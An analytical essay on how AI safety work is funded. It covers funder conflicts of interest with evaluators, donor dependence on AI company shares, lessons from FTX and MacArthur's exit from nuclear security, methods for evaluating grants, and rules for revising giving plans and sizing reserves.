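*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, makes the fullest case that evaluators are too close to AI companies. The Center for AI Safety got nearly half of its operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. The essay found no evidence that these ties have influenced Coefficient's grants. It misstates some totals, at one point giving $336 million as Coefficient's giving to all causes, when the true figure is over $7 billion.

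One of its examples is evidence against this. SaferAI, which scores companies on their safety practices, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round. An Anthropic researcher also advises it on how to score companies. Yet SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic still ranks first, so a critic could argue that SaferAI lowers every company's score but keeps the ranking that suits its funder.

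Evaluators have different rules about whose money they accept. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, but Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the research group FAR AI had no published policy on gifts from these companies' employees.

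Even METR depends on AI companies for access. It can test unreleased models only because OpenAI and Anthropic let it, and they could withdraw that access after a harsh report. Donors cannot fix this with money, but they can support laws that give evaluators a right to test.

Holly Elmore, who runs the advocacy group PauseAI US, says Coefficient does not fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Alexander Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has no personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither statement is strong evidence, since funders refuse most applicants for ordinary reasons and few would admit to favouring a company.

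### What evidence would show influence

The clearest evidence that a funder had changed a grantee's findings would be an early draft with a harsher conclusion, together with messages showing why the grantee softened it. An evaluator can let an outside auditor check for this by fixing its scoring method before it sees the results and keeping every draft.

Statistics are less useful because the field is small. Suppose evaluators without AI-linked money criticise a company in 60 percent of their reports, and those with it do so in 40 percent. Researchers would need roughly 100 reports from each group to show reliably that this gap was not due to chance. They would also have to compare reports on similar models, and check whether evaluators funded by Anthropic's investors were unusually harsh on OpenAI as well as lenient on Anthropic.

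A funder can also shape a field's conclusions without changing anyone's mind. Suppose ten groups want to assess a company, and five are inclined to be harsh. If a funder supports all five lenient groups and one harsh one, five of the six reports will be lenient, even though every author is honest. Elmore's complaint is about this kind of selection. To test it, reviewers could score old applications with the applicants' names and policy views removed. If Coefficient had rejected groups that want a pause more often than others with the same score, the complaint would be much stronger. Only the funder has the rejected applications, so it would have to share them with reviewers it does not employ.

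### What the critics' totals mix together

Other critics make nearly the opposite charge, that AI safety money makes the public too afraid of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, described a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who maps the groups that warn about AI and traces much of their funding to a small circle of donors. Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map puts the total at $2.879 billion.

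The map that Roytburg describes covers hundreds of entities, from university laboratories to nonprofits and blogs. Their combined funding includes both technical research, such as studies of how models fail, and advocacy, such as campaigns to stop the development of those models. The total therefore shows how large the field has become, but not how much its donors spend on changing public opinion.

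A report by the Bull Moose Project, another critic, gives even larger figures of $5.9 billion spent and $37.8 billion pledged. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes these figures and calls the report's account deceptive. Only $611 million of the $5.9 billion, about a tenth, went to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations. The $37.8 billion matches Transformer's estimate of what Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to give away. That pledge names no recipients, and the founders run one of the largest AI companies, so it is odd to count the pledge as money for a campaign against AI.

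As evidence that the donors' money had shaped public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for the poll to show the effect of grants. The blogger Matthew Adelstein told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the donors worry about extinction. If the donors had manufactured the public's fears, those fears should be more like their own. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits.

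The charges that donors are too soft on AI companies and that they are too alarmist could both be true if donors favoured strict rules that Anthropic could meet more easily than its rivals. Showing this would require evidence about particular grants and rules, which these totals don't provide.

### What FTX taught grantees

Dependence on AI wealth would be risky even if donors never influenced research findings, because a fortune can disappear. The field's main example is FTX. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, said in February 2022 that it aimed to give at least $100 million that year, and by September it had committed about $160 million. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund's staff resigned and warned that many promised grants would go unpaid. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the loss to AI safety at roughly $32 million a year.

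Some grantees had already hired people or turned down other money. They looked for emergency support, and Open Philanthropy invited them to apply. The bankrupt company's estate also tried to recover money for its creditors from grantees who had received their grants. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to repay about $27 million.

Money from Anthropic is safer in some respects. The company has a real product and large revenue, and Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of honestly earned shares if the price later collapsed. But a crash would stop future gifts. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, thinks people in effective altruism are now wary of depending on a single donor.

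Having several funders protects a grantee only if the funders don't all lose wealth at the same time. A crash in AI shares would hit Tallinn, Anthropic's founders and staff, and the OpenAI Foundation at once. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) warns that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the companies' valuations. If half of the field's money came from AI shares and they lost 80 percent of their value, total funding would fall by about 40 percent.

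Such falls are plausible. In *Donors are holding AI wealth at enormous risk*, the donation adviser Lewars (2026) notes that AI hardware and semiconductor shares lost more than $1 trillion in July 2026. Lewars also cites a study of about 26,000 US stocks since 1926, in which most returned less over their lifetime than short-term government debt, and the most common result was a total loss. Yet when Anthropic's staff had a chance to sell shares in April, they kept so many that buyers could not get as many as they wanted.

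### Selling AI shares or keeping them as a hedge

Lewars advises donors to sell some of their AI shares and diversify. If AI shares crash, most other funders will have to cut back, so a dollar will do more good than usual. Only donors who have diversified will still have much to give.

The case for keeping the shares rests on mission hedging, which means holding investments that gain value if the problem gets worse. If AI advances quickly, the danger grows and AI shares probably rise, so the donor has more money when it is needed most. Tallinn has given this reason for investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety.

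A small example shows when each approach is better. In this example, AI progress is equally likely to speed up or stall. AI shares gain 80 percent if it speeds up and lose 80 percent if it stalls, while a diversified fund keeps its value either way, so both have an expected return of zero. At today's level of total funding, $1 million does 3 units of good if progress speeds up and 1 unit if it stalls. The good done grows with the logarithm of total funding, so $1 million does twice as much good if total funding halves. The last two columns give the expected good done by a donor who starts with $1 million.

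| Other funders' money | Good per $1M if AI speeds up | Good per $1M if AI stalls | Donor keeps AI shares | Donor diversifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| In AI shares | 1.7 | 5 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| In AI shares, with four times the danger if AI speeds up | 6.7 | 5 | 6.5 | 5.8 |

The donor should keep the AI shares if other funders' money is steady. If other funders also hold AI shares, they already provide the hedge, because they will be rich if AI speeds up and poor if it stalls. The donor then does more good by diversifying, unless the work is more than nine times as valuable in the faster world at the same level of funding.

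Most donors who can sell their AI shares should probably diversify, because so much of the field's expected money is in those shares. The exceptions are donors who think a stall would remove nearly all the danger and those who expect AI shares to earn much more than other investments. For a donor who believes MacAskill and Davidson's forecast of tenfold to hundredfold returns, those returns would easily outweigh the benefit of diversifying in this example.

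A hedge also fails if the donor cannot sell in time. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard. If progress becomes very fast, a donor may have only months to turn the gains into useful work. Donors who want a hedge without a stake in the companies their grantees evaluate could instead buy shares in chipmakers or power suppliers, although chip shares can also crash, as they did in July.

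### Private fortunes and public decisions

Some critics object to this giving even if the donors are honest and their fortunes are safe. The pace of AI development affects everyone, yet a few rich people decide which research and campaigns get money. The essayist McIntire calls the generous billionaire "a politician without voters" and argues that researchers learn to propose whatever donors like. McIntire adds that foundation money is partly public, because it is sheltered from tax.

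This last point is especially strong for gifts of AI shares. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire* explains that donors can deduct the full market value of shares after a company goes public and also avoid tax on the gain. Suppose a donor who pays 35 percent tax on income and 20 percent on gains owns $1 million of shares that cost almost nothing. If the donor sells the shares, the government collects $200,000. If the donor gives them away, it collects nothing and loses up to $350,000 more through the deduction. Taxpayers give up as much as $550,000 for a $1 million gift and have no say in where it goes.

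Berger answers in the interview with Smith that philanthropy should pay for things that have a strong ethical case but no majority or market behind them. He also thinks governments move too slowly to build the first safeguards for AI, and that companies should not simply regulate themselves. This is a good defence of funding safety tests that a government can later take over, but a weaker one of funding campaigns about how AI should develop, since voters can express their own views on that at elections.

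McIntire would tax the fortunes and give the money in large grants to established institutions, for purposes such as public services, debt relief and vaccines. Elected governments would then have more control, but McIntire's list does not include AI oversight, and a government that opposes regulation might never fund it. A donor can meet part of the objection by publishing the reasons for grants, supporting government testing institutes and paying for research by people who disagree with the donor.

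### Paying for journalism about AI

The same worry applies more strongly to journalism, because voters rely on reporters to tell them what companies and donors are doing. Tani reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has pledged $10 million by the end of 2027 for coverage of AI, including grants to newsrooms. Even if every story is fair, a newsroom could give AI risk more space than it otherwise would, because a grant pays for a reporter on that subject.

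To address concerns about company influence, Tarbell refuses gifts from companies that build the most advanced AI and, currently, from their employees. The rule still allows money from a foundation whose donors have invested in those companies. Coefficient is the primary funder of Transformer, which Tarbell publishes.

Transformer's article on Anthropic's future donors is a small test of its independence. It disclosed the tie to Coefficient and printed Elmore's accusation against it, as an independent newsroom should. But it disclosed Longview's donation to Tarbell only in a later update. Disclosure works better if an editor checks every story against a list of donors rather than relying on a reporter's memory. Donors can help by funding general coverage of AI over several years, with no right to see stories before publication.

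### Safeguards a donor can adopt

A donor should disclose any seat on a company's board and the value of any AI shareholdings, at least as a range such as $1 million to $5 million. Grantees can then name these interests in their reports. Moskovitz and Tuna could start by naming the nonprofit that received their Anthropic shares.

Disclosing a stake in a company does not remove the temptation to favour it. A donor with Anthropic shares can hand decisions about funding evaluators to a committee whose members have no financial or family ties to AI companies, and agree in advance not to overrule it. The donor would still choose how much to give in total, but could not punish one evaluator for a report critical of Anthropic.

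Many grantees avoid getting more than half of their income from one funder. Evaluators should also cap the combined share they get from funders with large AI holdings. An evaluator that gets 30 percent of its income from each of three AI shareholders meets the one-funder limit, but 90 percent of its income depends on the same industry. A combined cap of a third would let it survive a crash in AI valuations and make it easier to publish a report that all three dislike.

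Multi-year commitments protect grantees only if the donor has set the money aside. Lewars suggests working out how much one can securely commit for two years. Suppose a donor has $100 million in AI shares and promises $20 million a year for two years. If the shares fall by 80 percent before the first payment, the donor can pay only half of the promised $40 million. If the donor instead sells $40 million of shares when making the promise and puts the proceeds in short-term government bonds, the grantees receive the full amount.

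Funders without AI holdings are especially valuable to watchdogs such as evaluators and journalists. For example, the evaluator METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, a foundation outside the usual AI safety network. Donors whose wealth comes from other industries could fund watchdogs first. AI company employees could leave those grants to others and pay for clean air or malaria nets, where their shares create much less of a conflict.

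## Checking results and revising the plan

Donors trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened cannot measure their results as donors of malaria nets can, by comparing deaths in districts with and without the nets. Suppose the risk is 1 percent a year if a donor's grants do nothing and half a percent if they work. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 90 percent if the grants do nothing and 95 percent if they work. After ten such years, a donor who began 50 percent confident that the grants work should be only about 51 percent confident. The useful evidence is about earlier steps toward reducing the risk, such as whether anyone used the research they funded.

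| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, such as papers and tests | The grantee did the work | Whether anyone used it |
| Adoption by governments or companies | People with influence found the work useful | Whether it changed a decision |
| Later careers | Trainees work in the field | Whether they would have entered it anyway |
| Comparison with rejected applicants | How far a programme changed the careers of borderline applicants | Whether those careers lower the risk |
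| Outside review | How the results look to someone who did not choose the grants | Results that funders and grantees keep private |

Adoption is better evidence that a grant worked than a list of papers. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy spent about $25 million on tests of AI agents, some of which the US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using. A donor should also ask these users to name a decision that a test changed, such as a delayed release. If nobody can name one after two years, the test has probably measured a danger without reducing it.

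Coefficient's grantmakers also predict the main outcomes of the grants they approve and track whether those predictions come true. If a grantmaker gives each of 50 outcomes a 70 percent chance, about 35 should happen if the forecasts are reliable. If only 20 do, the grantmaker is too optimistic. A donor choosing an adviser can ask to see the adviser's forecasting record.

### The best evaluations of AI safety grants

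Few outsiders have evaluated AI safety grants. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched the internet for the results of 23 grants, worth $803,650 in total, at least two years after the fund made them. Eleven met or exceeded expectations, six fell short, and six left too little public information to judge. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40 percent. The rate is 48 percent if every grant that at least met expectations counts as a success, and would be 74 percent if all six unknown grants had also succeeded. A quick search can miss results, since some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing turned out to have unpublished work.

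The most detailed public evaluation of a training programme covers AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks. Holton and Yagudin traced the careers of 101 participants. Twenty-one had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, and eight of them plausibly changed direction because of it. Holton and Yagudin concluded that 5 to 10 percent of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each, but they could not measure the quality of the research. The camp's organisers commissioned the evaluation from a firm whose directors had attended the camp.

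Most programmes offer weaker evidence. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) checked 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate for their surveys. Response rates matter because people with good news are more likely to reply. If 46 percent of alumni respond, as in one MATS survey, and 80 percent of those work in AI safety, the share of all alumni who do could be from 37 to 91 percent. MATS treats the results of a 2025 survey of 123 alumni as an upper bound on its impact.

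Public career records don't depend on people answering a survey, but they don't show who would have entered the field anyway. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay looked up more than 600 current and former fellows from nine fellowships and found that around 80 percent of alumni were still working in AI safety. Clay did not determine how many of them would have entered the field without a fellowship.

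Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who were narrowly admitted to a programme with people who narrowly missed. The programmes already have application scores, and an evaluator could check public profiles to see who works full-time in AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision. The two groups are probably similar, because selection is imprecise. MATS (2026) found that application data explained at most about 25 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of its fellows.

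MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme, made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list. If 80 percent of applicants just above the admission cutoff later work in the field, compared with 60 percent of those just below it, an evaluator needs about 80 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Two rounds of applications should provide enough people. If the shares are 80 and 70 percent, the evaluator needs about 290 in each group, so several programmes would have to pool their records.

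Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to get people into the field faster, and that choosing fellows at random, as one commenter suggested, could waste mentors' scarce time. Neither point rules out Thomas-Walters's design, because it uses past decisions and could also measure how quickly people found jobs. Another commenter objected that a few outstanding fellows may account for most of a programme's value, and that no rejected applicant resembles them. Thomas-Walters answered that such people are the most likely to succeed without help. Even a perfect comparison wouldn't show whether employers could have hired someone equally good, so an evaluator would have to ask them.

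Kidd also said that Coefficient has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. To judge Coefficient's AI safety grants as a whole, donors have to rely mainly on what Coefficient and its grantees report about themselves. Publishing these investigations, with sensitive details removed, would be an easy improvement.

### How Coefficient fell behind on technical research

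In its clearest public admission of a mistake in AI safety, Coefficient Giving said it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety research. It explains that better models gave researchers new tools, such as ones for proving that code does what it should, and that AI progress drew more qualified people into the field. If its 2025 budget for this research would also have been right in 2024, the field went without $111 million for a year.

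"Slow to act" suggests that some staff held this view before the budget reflected it. Better forecasts alone would not have fixed that delay. For example, Coefficient could have agreed in advance to invite new proposals within three months if several grantees showed that AI had halved the time a standard research task takes.

### Why MacArthur left nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear risk funding is the best-documented case of a large funder leaving a field concerned with catastrophic risk. Between October 2014 and June 2020, its Nuclear Challenges programme made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations. The foundation wanted the system of nuclear treaties and norms to be stable by 2025, and it wanted an agreement by 2030 to end production of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium and eliminate existing stocks.

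The foundation hired outside evaluators, who used interviews, surveys, grant reports and an analysis of debates in Congress. *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) found that grantees had developed credible policies, kept rival governments talking and contributed to some national decisions, such as the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina. But the evaluators saw no clear path to the 2025 or 2030 goals. Several treaties had collapsed, and the system was considerably weaker than when the programme began. The foundation increased its grants to protect the system after Donald Trump's election in 2016, but did not significantly change its approach or the outcomes it expected.

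The MacArthur Foundation's summary in *Nuclear Challenges* is more favourable than the evaluation itself. It says the evaluation found "a significant impact" on nuclear risk, although the evaluators found it hard to connect the grants to the number of weapons or nuclear-armed countries. Donors should therefore read an evaluation itself rather than the funder's summary.

In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would leave the field, explaining in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that it saw no way to reach its goals in the time available. It also stressed that the evaluation was only one of several factors in the decision. Some observers took the exit as a sign that the grants had achieved too little, while others blamed internal politics and new priorities.

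The evaluation could not have settled whether to leave, because it assessed whether the programme was on course for its goals, not how much worse things would have been without it. Gienapp and colleagues call gains palliative if they slow a decline and transformative if they reverse it, and most of the progress on treaties was palliative. Slowing a decline can still be worth the money. An AI safety funder that would value such gains should say so at the start, or a later board may count them as failure.

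The MacArthur Foundation spent about $30 million on a three-year exit from nuclear funding. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), based on interviews with 68 people, reports that nearly half of the ten core organisations the foundation supported found some replacement money. Most still worried about the future, and a few grantees reported that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave.

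Estimates of the funding gap left by MacArthur's exit from nuclear security vary. In June 2022, *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) projected a gap of about $5 million a year after counting new funders. A higher estimate has the field's philanthropic income falling from $50 million to $30 million a year, which is consistent with the roughly $18 million a year MacArthur had been giving. One expected replacement, FTX's charitable arm, had planned to give about $10 million a year but collapsed five months after Toma's estimate. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that nuclear security suffered more than the other fields MacArthur was leaving because it had few other funders. AI safety is even more exposed to a funder's sudden exit, since Coefficient supplied about 70 percent of its money in 2025, compared with perhaps a third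 of nuclear security's money from MacArthur.

### Writing a revision rule in advance

A revision rule specifies an event that would change the plan, how the donor will recognise it, and what will change. Writing the rule early makes the donor less likely to overreact to news or keep delaying a change.

The table is for a donor with $100 million who gives $9 million a year and keeps another $4 million in reserve. The thresholds and amounts are examples that each donor should replace with their own.

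| Trigger | Giving next year | Reserve | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent index of AI abilities rises at twice its usual rate for six months | $11M | Cut to $2M and give the rest now | Move $1M from building institutions to work that helps within a year |
| The index rises at less than half its usual rate for a year | $7M | Keep $4M | Move $1M to training and long-term research |
| Outside investigators confirm that AI played a major part in a disaster | $9M | Release up to $2M | Pay for the investigation and strengthen the layer that failed |
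| A new law requires outside audits of advanced models | $9M | Release up to $1M | Train auditors and stop funding work to pass the law |
| Shares in the leading AI companies fall by 80 percent | $9M, even if the donor's capital has shrunk | Release up to $4M | Rescue strong teams in any layer that have lost their funders |
| A new funder commits over $500M a year to AI safety | $11M until the money arrives, then $7M | Keep $4M | Prepare organisations to grow, then move to layers the new funder neglects |

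The spending rates for a jump or a stall come from the same calculation as the 9 percent rate. If the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 rises from 33 to 50 percent, the expected wait falls from 11.5 to about 9 years, and the best spending rate rises to 11 percent. If the chance falls to 15 percent, the wait grows to about 15 years and the rate falls to 7 percent. In both cases, the chance that AGI arrives in the years 2030 to 2036 is set at 20 percent.

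Coefficient is already giving more to global health because it expects new funders there. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) explains that Coefficient's modelling favours keeping total funding in the field smooth over time.

A crash may coincide with a stall in AI progress. A commenter in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) suggests that losing the money might not matter much, because funding would be worth less then. That could be true for urgent work, but good teams would take years to rebuild. The donor should rescue the strongest teams first, then follow the rule for a stall if the index confirms one.

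### How large the reserve should be

A reserve is useful if a dollar does more good after one of these events than it does today. But if nothing happens, the donor has delayed useful work. Let p be the chance of needing the next dollar of reserve, v its value if needed and u its value if not, both relative to giving it now. It is worth holding if:

p × v + (1 − p) × u > 1

Suppose that a dollar does twice as much good in an emergency as it does now, and that a dollar left unused for two years loses 10 percent of its value. The donor should then keep adding to the reserve until the chance of needing the next dollar falls to about 9 percent (0.1/1.1).

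| Event within two years | Chance | Extra grants it would call for |
|---|---|---|
| Crash in AI shares | 15% | $4M |
| Serious incident | 30% | $2M |
| New law | 30% | $1M |

These chances are guesses. One of Chen's commenters cites an estimate from the AI model Claude of a 10 percent chance that AI companies' valuations or revenue will fall by 80 percent within two years, but would have guessed higher.

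If the events are independent, the donor has a 23 percent chance of needing at least $3 million, a 15 percent chance of needing at least $4 million, and an 8 percent chance of needing at least $5 million. The best reserve is therefore $4 million. It rises to $5 million if emergency money does three times as much good as money today, and falls to $3 million if it does only one and a half times as much. If unused money would lose 40 percent of its value because AGI might arrive before the donor spends it, $2 million is enough, which is why the donor cuts the reserve after a jump in AI abilities.

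The donor should keep the reserve in cash or short-term government bonds, choose likely recipients in advance, and refill the reserve the year after using it. The reserve could also cover the last-minute spending that Cook and Corlouer call a "fire alarm".

### Common mistakes

Changing course with every new forecast is a mistake. For example, halving the weight of the expert panel in the earlier average raises the best spending rate only from 9 to about 10 percent. Grantees who hired and dismissed people after each such change would lose more than the donor gained. A donor could keep the current rate until the calculated best rate differs from it by at least two percentage points.

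Funders can mistake the amount of money they grant for success. Reid reports that Coefficient has funded 30 grants on GiveWell's recommendation so far in 2026, worth about $373 million. Those figures measure effort. For one of the grants, $10 million for contraceptives, Reid also gives an estimate of the result, about 920,000 years of protection for couples who would not otherwise have had it. AI safety funders can rarely be so precise, but they can state what should be different in two years if a grant works.

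Funders also find it hard to close programmes. The Hewlett Foundation began its nuclear programme in 2008 as a temporary effort but set no end date, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). It extended the programme in 2011 and made the last grants in 2014. MacArthur's staff concluded from their own exit that a funder should start a programme with a concrete plan for ending it. A donor could close each programme after three years unless someone who did not run it would choose to start it again today. Grantees should know the three-year date from their first grant and, if the programme closes, receive smaller payments for two more years while they look for other funders.
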